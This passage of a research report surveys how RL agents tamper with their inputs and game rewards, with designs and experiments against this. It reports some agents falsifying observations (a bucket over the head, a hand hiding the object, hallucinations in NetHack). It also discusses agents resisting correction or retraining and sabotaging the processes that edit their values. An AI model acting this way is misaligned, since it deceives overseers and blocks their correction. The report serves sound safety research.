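Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the agent's model assigns to state $s$ after action $a$, $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability it assigns to observing reward $r$ in that state, and $u(s)$ is the utility of the state. The observed reward $r$ doesn't occur in $V_u$, so changing the camera's input doesn't by itself change an action's value. If the cleaning robot evaluates covering its lens, its model predicts a black picture and four dirty tiles, and the utility is calculated from the tiles. With the earlier figures, covering is worth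 −40 and cleaning −5.61, the same as under the true objective.

Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents using the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that provides the most pleasant delusions. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but Hibbard's agent would refuse.

The design needs an accurate model, and someone has to write a utility function in terms of that model's states. If the model is a neural network, its states are long lists of numbers, none of them labelled "dirty tile". Everitt and Hutter also point out that the state of the world includes the state of the sensors, so a badly chosen utility function can assign high utility to self-delusion itself.

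Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. A planner uses its predictive model to condense past observations and actions into a belief state $B_t$, such as a probability for each possible arrangement of dirt. The reward program takes this belief state as input instead of the latest picture, so the picture affects the reward only by changing what the agent believes about the room. A robot that knows it has just covered its lens has no reason to believe that the tiles have become clean.

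For this to work, the reward program has to read the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs have to keep track of the task. Everitt and colleagues consider both conditions achievable in their puzzle with fake diamonds. The agent sees the real diamonds at the start, and adding a fifth fake clears its view again, so a model has to keep track of where the real diamonds are to predict future pictures well. A cloth that stays on the lens permanently is a harder case. The dirt it hides no longer affects any future picture, so a model trained only to predict pictures doesn't need to keep track of it. The designers could still withhold reward unless the agent's beliefs clearly show a clean floor.

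A simpler solution, at least in theory, is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward program could check the history and reward the agent only while it has followed that policy. In the diamond puzzle, the program would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical, since anyone who knew the right policy could program it directly. But history-based rewards don't require the learner to have a world model. If a model-free robot's reward program had recorded four dirty tiles before the picture went black, the robot could receive −4 afterwards, and its updates would then give it no reason to cover the lens again. The reward program would have to detect each form of tampering from the history, and the program itself could still be altered.

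### Keeping the present reward program

Belief-based rewards protect against false input. They don't stop an agent from rewriting the program that calculates the reward. Everitt and colleagues trace a remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 2007 on agents that can change any part of their own code. At step $k$, such an agent judges all future states by the reward program it has now. It maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

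where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the version of the reward program in force at that step. If the cleaning robot could make its program return 5 for every picture, an ordinary planner would predict a reward of 5 per step. A planner of this kind, which Everitt and colleagues call a current-reward-function agent, would apply today's program to the predicted room and get −4. The path from its action through the altered program to its objective has gone.

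The result depends on three assumptions. The reward program must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must depend only on the state of the world. For some versions of the design, it must also carry no information about what the world will do next. The first assumption fails, for example, if other people can read the program, because the agent could then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The current program can also give high reward to false future inputs, so the design must use predicted states or beliefs as the program's input to prevent input tampering as well.

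An agent's program can also change, and its later actions will then follow the changed program. In the puzzle with changeable reward weights, the program wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes a user's tile, which corrects it. Planners that allow for the effect of this correction on their later actions avoid the user, leave the weights alone and gather rocks. Planners that ignore the effect choose each action as if the current program would govern all later ones. They have no reason to avoid the user, so they receive the correction and gather diamonds as intended. Which version is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the program or about losing the ability to correct it.

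Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes in its own behaviour, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that bootstraps from the action the learner takes next, may take them into account. Neither algorithm is a current-reward-function agent, because neither can apply its present reward program to an imagined state. Both learn from the reward they receive, even if it is forged.

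Belief-based agents face the same choice about their predictive models. A model might encode 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), but encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. A fixed reward program that reads the first number would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may resist further training to preserve its model. An agent that plans as if its current model will guide all its later actions has no such incentive.

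Some designs let an agent plan for corrections without trying to influence them. In one, the agent infers the intended reward function directly from what the user says or does. The designers have to specify how this evidence relates to the user's wishes, since the agent can't learn that from its own data. In another, the agent predicts what the reward program would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises that program's reward. Nothing the agent actually does can change what that program would have been, but the agent needs a model that accurately predicts events that didn't happen. Either agent may still want more information than people wish to give. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

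### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of a reward signal, which lets people say how satisfied they are without writing a utility function. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It starts with a probability $C(u)$ for each candidate function $u$, revises it to $C(u \mid s,r)$ after observing reward $r$ in state $s$, and values an action by

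$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r).$$

By itself, this formula gives the same values as $V_{\text{RL}}$, because the only candidates that remain after the agent has observed $r$ are those that assign the utility $r$ to the state. Everitt and Hutter show the consequence with a chess agent that can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that makes losing worth −1, and 1/3 to one that makes losing worth 1. If it loses and fixes its sensor at 1, the tampered evidence rules out the function that penalises losing. The agent therefore expects a value of 1 from losing and prefers it to the neutral position.

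They therefore restrict the agent to actions that keep its two sets of predictions consistent. For every state that an action might lead to, the rewards it expects to observe must have the same probabilities as the rewards its candidate utility functions imply, so that $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$. With the sensor fixed at 1, the losing agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but its candidate functions give that reward a probability of only 1/3. The restriction rules the action out. For all permitted actions, the objective reduces to

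$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

from which the reward has vanished. Losing is now worth $\tfrac23(-1) + \tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The restriction removes the path from an action, through a falsified reward, to the agent's opinion of what is valuable. It doesn't prevent learning, because an honest reward can still change that opinion once it arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge. Deciding to open it shouldn't change your expectation of finding milk, but seeing the milk should.

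A test of the idea used a small program with 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor settings. A reward-maximising planner always chose the sensor setting that gave the highest reward reading. The restricted agent chose among the permitted actions, and under most parameter settings all of these left the sensor accurate.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for later work. It also requires the probabilities assigned to the candidate functions to match the model's predictions wherever the sensor is accurate. In the toy program, two states known to be free of tampering were enough to work out these probabilities, but there were only ten candidates. The theorem removes the incentive to tamper, but some tampering is still possible. In the neutral chess position, for example,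 a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because the agent expects a reward of 0 there anyway.

### When the model is wrong, or the values are learned

All these designs rely on something inside the agent instead of the sensor. Suppose the cleaning robot trained its model on pictures taken when nothing covered the lens. A picture without dirt always meant a clean floor, so the model may represent the floor only by what the picture shows. A utility function defined on that model would be equivalent to the old tile count, and covering the lens would maximise it. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that more data from the same corruptible channel can't be relied on to correct the model.

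Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his design needs an accurate model but argues that an inaccurate one would cause serious failures of a much simpler kind than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair if the model's errors are random, but a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted utility, so it tends to select plans whose results its model overestimates, much as the maximiser in the ten rooms settled where corruption might have inflated the reward.

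An agent could also tamper with its beliefs. If it maximised the reward calculated from its future model, it could alter that model to represent every room as clean. Judging plans by the present model removes this incentive, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent could still find beliefs that the reward program scores incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a way of gaming the reward, which is possible even if the agent doesn't tamper with its sensor or model.

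The most practical difficulty is that many planners have no utility function over states of the world. They learn a value function from observed reward, as a Q-learner does, and use their world model to find states with high values. In the two-situation example, the Q-learner valued T at 12.8 after its first stay there but still rated covering the sensor at 0. A planner that knows covering leads to T can use the new value immediately, so here the world model makes the agent learn to tamper faster. It rates covering at $0.9 \times 12.8 \approx 11.5$ and working at 10, so it covers the sensor at the next opportunity.

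### Planners that foresee wireheading and decline it

Byrnes argues that even a planner with learned values may reject tampering that it foresees. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a learner with a world model and a separate value function. This learner has to estimate what a hypothetical situation would earn from the rewards it has received, because it can't run its reward program on that situation as a current-reward-function agent can.

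Byrnes pictures the learner as an agent with desires and "a little demon" that edits them. If the agent rates a situation at 10 and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. The demon stands for a simple update rule that doesn't understand the world or the agent's desires. The desires attach to concepts in the world model, such as food, friendship or a clean floor. Once the agent has learned enough about itself, the reward signal may become one of these concepts, and the agent may then come to want it.

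Whether a world model would prevent wireheading depends partly on timing, because credit may go mainly to events slightly before the unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late. It also depends on what Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and much later learns that certain signals in the brain predict them too. By then the prediction error is zero, so the new knowledge doesn't make the signals desirable. This is the blocking effect from the animal experiments on addiction. A bias towards simple functions of sensory input could instead favour the reward signal.

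A planner that already values clean floors could therefore discover its reward counter, predict that setting it would bring an enormous reward, and still not want to, because its present desires concern the floor, which would stay dirty. Hibbard similarly explains why he doesn't take methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now. This offers a mechanism for Turner's claim that training an agent with reward need not make reward its goal.

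Byrnes doesn't predict that planners will always decline to wirehead. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, where it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have only the weak drive, if wanting to feel good counts as a wireheading drive. He says only that a robot whose designers control it with a reward button "might or might not" want to take the button from them.

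His argument also applies less well after an accident. Finders keepers works while existing desires predict the reward correctly. If a cloth falls on the lens and the reward rises to 2 when the agent expected 1, there is a prediction error again, and the agent has to assign the credit to something, which may be the cloth, the darkness or the reward signal. The planner then has a new desire and a world model to pursue it with, so the agent is most likely to decline to tamper before it has first experienced tampering.

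Declining to wirehead may also cause problems, because an agent that wants to keep its present desires has a motive to sabotage the process that edits them, including edits that its designers want. Byrnes expects this by default unless the agent comes to endorse the process. He suggests that designers might find the concept of the reward signal in the world model and fix its desirability at neutral, but this would require tools for reading the model that he doesn't claim to have. In *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, one of two imagined speakers is more pessimistic and expects an AI with brain-like learning to end up wanting something like wireheading, either reward for its own sake or the power to force people to provide it.

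### Planning inside model-free networks

"Model-free" describes a training algorithm, not what a network learns to represent. "World model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit model of the world.

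*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looked for planning inside a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get them stuck. The network, a type called DRC, has no explicit world model, but earlier work had found that such networks behave as if they plan. A large collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour, so the researchers searched the network's internal activity for concepts useful for planning. They found three kinds of evidence that it had learned such concepts and was using them, and describe this as the first non-behavioural evidence that model-free training can produce internal planning. The study covers one type of network in a puzzle where pushing boxes is the only way to earn reward, so it shows that such planning can arise but not how often.

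*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) considers agents that receive a goal, such as bringing the environment into a certain state, and choose their actions accordingly. It proves that if such an agent's regret stays below a certain bound on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The paper's method recovers this model from the agent's policy and goals, which reverses ordinary planning, where a policy is derived from a model and a goal. The result is plausible because if an agent reliably chooses the more promising of two routes, whatever the goal, its choices reveal which route is more likely to succeed.

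The theorem applies only to environments that the agent can observe fully, so it doesn't cover a robot with a cloth over its lens. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. It also proves the result for less general agents than the original theorem required. Neither version covers the Q-learner with two situations, because it pursues a single reward and can't be instructed to pursue others.

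The theorems also concern the information in a policy, and an agent could contain that information without using it to act. The Sokoban study is stronger evidence here because it found that the network used its concepts to plan. But this planning only lets the network foresee the results of its actions. A model-free algorithm still trains the network on observed reward, so if covering the lens has once produced high reward, planning could help the network reach the cloth again, or a switch that has the same effect.

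## What have simple learners done when they could falsify their input?

Most experiments put a learner in a small simulated world where it can tamper with its input. In two described earlier, Q-learning settled on a tile with a corrupt reward, and a standard agent carried off the blocks that stored its reward. The others differ mainly in what the learner can falsify and how easily it discovers that it can. Researchers usually built in the flaw, so the results show what the updates do once a learner has found a way to tamper. They are weaker evidence of how often a learner would find one elsewhere.

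### A bucket over the agent's head

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes an early test, the tomato-watering task. The agent walks around a grid and waters tomatoes by stepping onto their cells. At every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a performance score that the agent never receives counts those that are. If the agent steps into the cell containing a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, and every tomato then looks watered. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, after which everything resets.

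With ten watered tomatoes, for instance, the chance that at least one dries out on a given step is about one in four. An agent that really waters the tomatoes therefore has to keep walking and can't hold the full count for long, whereas an agent in the bucket gets the full count at every step.

Leike and colleagues trained two model-free learners for a million steps each. Rainbow is an improved version of the deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. A2C is a policy gradient method that uses learned values as its baseline. Both reached a high observed reward but a poor performance score, because they learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. Leike and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times, dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable, and reported the result only as curves averaged over the remaining 15. If "worst" meant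 the lowest observed reward, this could have removed runs in which an agent never learned to use the bucket. The experiment shows that both algorithms can learn to tamper with their input, but not how reliably they do.

The paper lists the task under reward gaming, but in this report's terms it is input tampering, because the agent changes how the tomatoes appear in its observation. The same set of grids includes a boat race that is gaming in the narrow sense, since the agent's observations of the course are accurate. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and both algorithms learned to step back and forth on the track instead of completing laps. The two failures need different fixes, but the algorithms learned both in the same way.

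Leike and colleagues concede that the tomato task may seem unfair, because the agent has no way to tell the bucket from a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once.

Others have since reused these grids, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes text versions for language models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a tomato grid where the learner inferred the reward from preferences between pairs of attempts. After 1800 preferences, one method had learned to reward every entry into a tomato's cell, although the true reward counted only the first visit, which waters the plant. Its agent stayed at a single tomato. The input here was accurate but the learned reward was wrong, so the agent was gaming its reward.

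### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to train a robot hand to grasp objects without writing a reward function. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the program inferred a reward function from the choices. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, the person saw the scene from only one angle. The learner never learned to grasp the object and instead put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding it.

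Each time the person preferred such a clip, the inferred reward for that position would have risen, and the learner would have moved there more often. The account is a first-hand anecdote, with no scores or number of runs. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* classifies the gripper's behaviour as reward hacking, where a measurement works as designed but captures the goal poorly. By the test of Everitt and colleagues, however, it is input tampering. The team meant the video to show whether the hand held the object, and although the camera worked as designed, the hand's position meant the video no longer showed this. The repair fits that reading, since the team improved the view and left the goal unchanged.

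A learner can fool a program in the same way. In the dungeon game NetHack, monsters and other characters appear as symbols on the screen. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent was recorded as succeeding in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but it was spending its time on the first level, hunting a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster look like a random other one at each step. Often one eventually looked like the Oracle. The reward program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

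This is input tampering, and the game's makers had not planted the opportunity for it as a test. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found the trick. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more deeply, guided by an extra reward based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. Better exploration is normally an improvement, but here it seems to have led the learner to a flaw.

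Tampering can also reduce an agent's total reward when later rewards depend on actually achieving what it faked. Baker and colleagues (2022) had an agent imitate videos of people playing Minecraft, then rewarded it for obtaining items. A glitch in the game lets a player make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The item is useless, but the reward program counts it, and one version of the agent learned to collect rewards this way. It then lacked the real crafting table it needed to make a pickaxe. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games avoided this problem. This was probably because it already crafted the basic tools properly, which led to larger rewards that it would have missed by using the glitch.

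Dharna and colleagues collected cases in which learners found such flaws without anyone planting them. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Drug-like rewards and noisy televisions

Two other well-known experiments concern rewards that draw a learner away from its task without falsifying anything. Behzadan and colleagues (2018) studied Q-learning agents that played the video game Snake and could obtain a drug-like reward. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving*, they derived the parameter values under which the agents develop "addictive" policies. The outcome depends on parameters, which fits the earlier inequality for when tampering is worthwhile. If the game gives the drug reward as programmed, the agent is exploiting a badly chosen reward rule, and its input remains accurate.

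The other experiment used a curious agent, whose reward is the error in its own predictions. This encourages exploration because familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward. Burda and colleagues (2019) gave the agent a "noisy TV", whose pictures it could not learn to predict, and an action that changed the channel. The TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents still found the task reward.

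This is also gaming, because the agent accurately sees what is on the television. The television resembles a delusion box only in that the agent controls much of what it observes. Unlike Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, a curious agent seeks observations it can't predict.

The same thing happened by accident in a project Peter Whidden described in 2024, which trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. The program stored reduced screen images and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. At first the agent soon left the starting room, but it then stayed in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This problem is easy for a designer to fix because the screens are genuine and the rule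 just counts too many of them as new, whereas a higher threshold would not have helped with the bucket, where the picture itself is false.

### Faults that random actions rarely find

An agent moving at random soon reaches the tomato bucket. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) also tested faults that random movement is unlikely to trigger, by adding false rewards to three standard simulated robots.

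| Robot | What triggers the false reward | Amount | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm | Keeping its tip in a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row | 50, once | Holding a button that tampers with the reward |
| Ant, a walker | Hitting the ground hard while moving fast | 10 times the contact force | A motion sensor overloaded by heavy footfalls |
| HalfCheetah, a runner | Lowering its front while moving fast | 1 per millimetre of depth | A speed sensor too close to the ground |

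The researchers trained each robot ten times with TD3, a model-free method that learns values and a separate policy for continuous actions such as motor torques. TD3 learned to pursue the false reward in all three tasks. The arm's intended task was to reach a target that moved to a random place in each episode. While practising this task, TD3 consistently discovered the false reward when the target happened to lie inside the hidden region. The walker that pursued the false reward earned a lower return than an agent that never received any, perhaps because a gait that produces hard impacts is too unstable to learn well.

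In the grid tasks, a variant of the deep Q-network trained for 10,000 steps without the means of tampering, then for 10,000 steps with it. The agent had already trained on watering tomatoes when the bucket appeared, but this did not stop it from learning to use the bucket.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a defence based on keeping the present reward program. A Q-learner can't normally do this, so they add a reward model, a network first trained on safe experience to predict rewards. When an observed reward differs from the prediction, the program makes two temporary copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and the other without it. It runs both copies in a simulation and scores them with the reward model and values from before this training. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the learner discards that experience. If each score is within $\epsilon$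 of the true return, the filter rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, because the errors in the two scores can add up to at most $2\epsilon$.

Over ten runs in each of seven tasks, the filtered learners performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward, but input tampering was the hardest case. In the tomato task, the defence worked only with a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes. If the simulation had reproduced what the agent would see, the simulated agent wearing the bucket would have seen only watered tomatoes, and the reward model could have given it full reward. The researchers therefore had to supply accurate information about the world from outside the corrupted channel, and a robot with a cloth over its lens doesn't have that information.

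Much of the protection may also come from the safe experience. Without it, the filter did no better than the ordinary learner in a task where the agent moves a box. A simpler method trained the reward model on safe experience, froze it, and used its predictions in place of observed rewards. Without a filter, this matched learners trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In a sixth, where a supervisor punishes a shortcut only when present, the frozen model's predictions were wrong, and nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, a drop the filtered learners avoided.

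### A robot that hides dirt from its sensor

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built almost exactly the case of the cleaning robot and the rug. The robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one load of dirt at a time, which it must empty into the bin before collecting another. It can also cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells, excluding the bin, that are empty or covered, so the reading is 20 at the start and 24 at most. The true reward is the number of loads delivered to the bin, up to 4.

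Covering dirt is input tampering if the designers meant the sensor to register all the dirt, as the choice of true reward implies. Picking up dirt and never delivering it also raises the sensor's reading, but this is gaming because the cell really is clean. Only the reward is false, since the learner's network receives an accurate view of the whole grid, with a separate code for covered cells.

Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, for 40 steps each. The policy that covered dirt always ended with a reading of 24 and a true reward of 0, while the policy that delivered dirt averaged nearly the same final reading, 23.9, but a true reward of 3.6.

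Osei then trained a deep Q-network for 500 episodes, using the rise in the sensor reading as its reward. He added a small bonus for approaching the next dirty cell or the bin, in a form that does not change which policy is best. Covering or vacuuming a cell earns a point immediately, while delivery earns none and only frees the robot to collect another load. Random exploration also finds covering easily because it takes a single action, whereas a delivery takes a long sequence. The trained agent covered two cells and delivered nothing, ending with a sensor reading of 23 and a true reward of 0.

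A robot that does nothing already gets a reading of 20 out of 24, so the agent's reading of 23 is a gain of only 3. The agent also did not exploit the sensor fully, since covering all four dirty cells would have given a reading of 24.

A second agent trained for 800 episodes with a penalty of 2 for every cell it covered, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. It also finished with a reading of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two loads.

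### What the accounting identity implies

Osei proves an exact relation between the three totals for an episode. Let $P$ be the rise in the sensor reading, $D$ the number of loads delivered, and $C$ the cost, which is the number of penalised events before multiplying by 2. Then

$$P = D + C.$$

The proof follows what can happen to each piece of dirt.

| By the end of the episode, the robot has | Adds to $P$ | Adds to $D$ | Adds to $C$ |
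|---|---|---|---|
| covered it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| delivered it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| picked it up and not delivered it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| left it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the first number is the sum of the other two, so the totals agree for any policy. For the penalised agent, the numbers were 3 = 2 + 1. Checking this sum on trained agents can reveal programming mistakes, but it is not evidence that the penalty works.

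The cost therefore equals the amount by which the sensor overstates the robot's work. If the designers stopped each episode after $K$ penalised events, the true reward would be at least $P - K$. Osei suggests this limit but did not test it. The limit would cap the overstatement but would not make the robot do any cleaning, since a robot that stands still also satisfies the bound, with a true reward of 0.

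The identity has another consequence, which weakens the case for the penalty. Leaving aside the approach bonus and discounting, the penalised agent's total reward for an episode is

$$P - 2C = (D + C) - 2C = D - C.$$

This is the true reward minus the cost. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, it would equal the true reward. Osei emphasises that the agent never receives the true reward, but a designer who can calculate the cost can get the true reward by subtracting the cost from the rise in the reading. The penalty relies on a second measurement to detect rugs and undelivered loads, which the cheap sensor could not detect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to repair a reward when the designers have no better measurement.

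### Was it the penalty?

The two agents differed in more than the penalty. The second trained for 300 more episodes, all after exploration had dropped to 5% random actions. It also learned from 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. Osei introduces these demonstrations as part of the remedy but lists them among the settings for both agents "except where noted", and notes no exception, so it is unclear whether the first agent had them. If it did, it hid dirt even though half its training data showed honest cleaning, which makes its result more striking. Otherwise, the demonstrations could explain the second agent's deliveries.

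The demonstrations seem to matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote them in the learner's memory, and the true reward then fell back towards the first agent's level. With the penalty, covering a cell brings 1 − 2 = −1, which is enough to explain why the second agent stopped covering. But the penalty doesn't help the agent find the long sequence of actions that ends at the bin, and the demonstrations show that sequence directly.

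The penalty for undelivered dirt is weaker than the penalty for covering. It arrives only at the last step, and the discount factor is 0.95. Ignoring the approach bonus, it outweighs the point for picking up the dirt only if the robot picked it up no more than 13 steps before the last step. The network's input also doesn't include the time, so the learner can't tell when the last step is coming.

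Some of the published figures conflict. Osei gives the first agent a final reading of 23 and a rise of 2, but a rise of 2 from 20 gives 22. With two cells covered and nothing delivered, the reading could reach 23 only if the robot ended the episode carrying a third piece of dirt, and the cost would then be 3, not the reported 2. Osei also writes that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but it covered nothing and its cost was 1, so it must have finished with an undelivered load. These errors don't affect the comparison between the first agent's zero deliveries and the second's two.

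Both agents trained and performed on one fixed layout, and Osei doesn't say how many times training was repeated. The first agent's behaviour is still credible, because the reward makes hiding dirt easier and quicker than removing it, and other learners behaved similarly with the tomatoes. The benefit of the penalty is much less certain. Measuring it would require training agents with and without the penalty, in each case with and without demonstrations, for the same number of episodes and on many layouts.

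## Is a reward with an upper limit safe from a model-free learner?

In most of these experiments, tampering earned more observed reward than doing the task. Designers could try to prevent this by limiting what tampering can earn. If an agent can earn at most $B$ without doing the task, and can earn more than $B$ by doing it, then every optimal policy does the task.

Limiting the reward per step does not always prevent wireheading. The cleaning robot's reward never exceeds 0 at any step, but covering the lens still earns the most because it reaches 0 soonest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the same point about a robot that closes its eyes. It suggests that a cap can rule out unlikely strategies with very large rewards, but that designers may need to cap the total reward rather than the reward per step.

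Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues for objectives modelled on biological needs, where too much food counts against an agent as well as too little. Such an objective has a best level, so an agent gains nothing by going past it. Pihlakas concludes that bounded objectives lower the stakes and reduce the incentive for extreme actions. This argument concerns which behaviour gets the most reward, and a learner may fail to find that behaviour.

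### Rewards for reducing a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give such rewards a mathematical form. They describe an animal's internal state $H_t$ by quantities such as its temperature and glucose level, each of which has an ideal value. The drive $D(H_t)$ measures how far the state is from the ideal, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

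$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

A drink therefore rewards a thirsty animal, while drinking far too much brings a negative reward. Over a whole episode, the rewards sum to $(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots$, and everything cancels except the first drive and the last. An animal can't gain extra reward by getting thirsty repeatedly, because it first loses what the next drink gives back.

Without discounting, two courses of action with the same start and end states would have the same value, even if one took the animal close to death. With a discount factor below 1, the total discounted reward is $D_0$ minus $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted sum of all later drives. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the policy with the most reward also keeps the animal closest to its ideal state.

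Their proof requires an accurate estimate of how much each outcome reduces the drive. They suggest that animals judge this by taste, and like saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate its effect. In that case the terms no longer cancel. If the taste of a sip earns a reward of 1 but the sip leaves the need unchanged, the next sip earns 1 again, and the total has no limit. A need-based reward is bounded only if each calculation starts from the level where the last one ended.

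To model over-eating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus $T$ to the reward for each portion of very tasty food. The bonus also removes the upper limit. If the drive is the squared distance from the ideal and a portion raises the internal state by $K$, the bonus has the same effect as raising the ideal by $T/(2K)$. In their simulations, animals with such food kept eating after they had met their needs.

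### A reset action in two small tasks

*Satisfied, Not Solving*, a late-2026 preprint by Chase Metoyer, tests whether a cap protects a need-based reward from PPO, a policy gradient method. The agent acts in two grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection and sees only a 7 × 7 section of the grid. In DoorKey, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, and faster success earns more.

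Metoyer added a reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need lies between 0 and 1, starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door lowers the corresponding need to 0. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, which is $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ at the start of each episode.

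In half of the comparison, an action that otherwise does nothing sets all three needs to 0. This is input tampering, because it falsifies the record the program uses to calculate the reward. The agent doesn't have to search for this action, since it is one of only seven and is always available.

The need-based rewards cancel as before, even with the reset. If $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$, an episode of $T$ steps has the discounted return

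$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big[D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}\big] - \gamma^{T-1} D_T.$$

Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the return is at most the starting drive of 0.75. Pressing reset makes the next drive 0, which is a value the drive can take anyway, so the limit still holds. An agent that presses reset at the start earns about 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves them, the drive climbs to 0.03 over the next 16 steps. The agent loses 0.03 in small negative rewards, and a second press only restores this loss.

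An episode without success can therefore earn at most 0.75, however often the agent presses. Metoyer compared this with successful routes on 200 layouts of each task. With the reset available, the best route on every layout earned at least 1.462, nearly twice the cap, and used the reset once or twice. In a simplified grid, using the reset added 0.012 to the best possible return with slow growth of 1/160 per step, and 0.048 with faster growth of 1/40. So the agent has a slight incentive to tamper but no incentive to neglect the task. Metoyer checked the successful routes only after the experiments, and the comparison assumes an agent that sees the whole grid.

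### The learner fails anyway

Each training run lasted 2 million steps and started from its own random seed. A run counted as solved if at least 90% of episodes succeeded during the last tenth of training. Some settings used advantage normalisation, which rescales PPO's estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, so that they have the same spread in every small batch of data.

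| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

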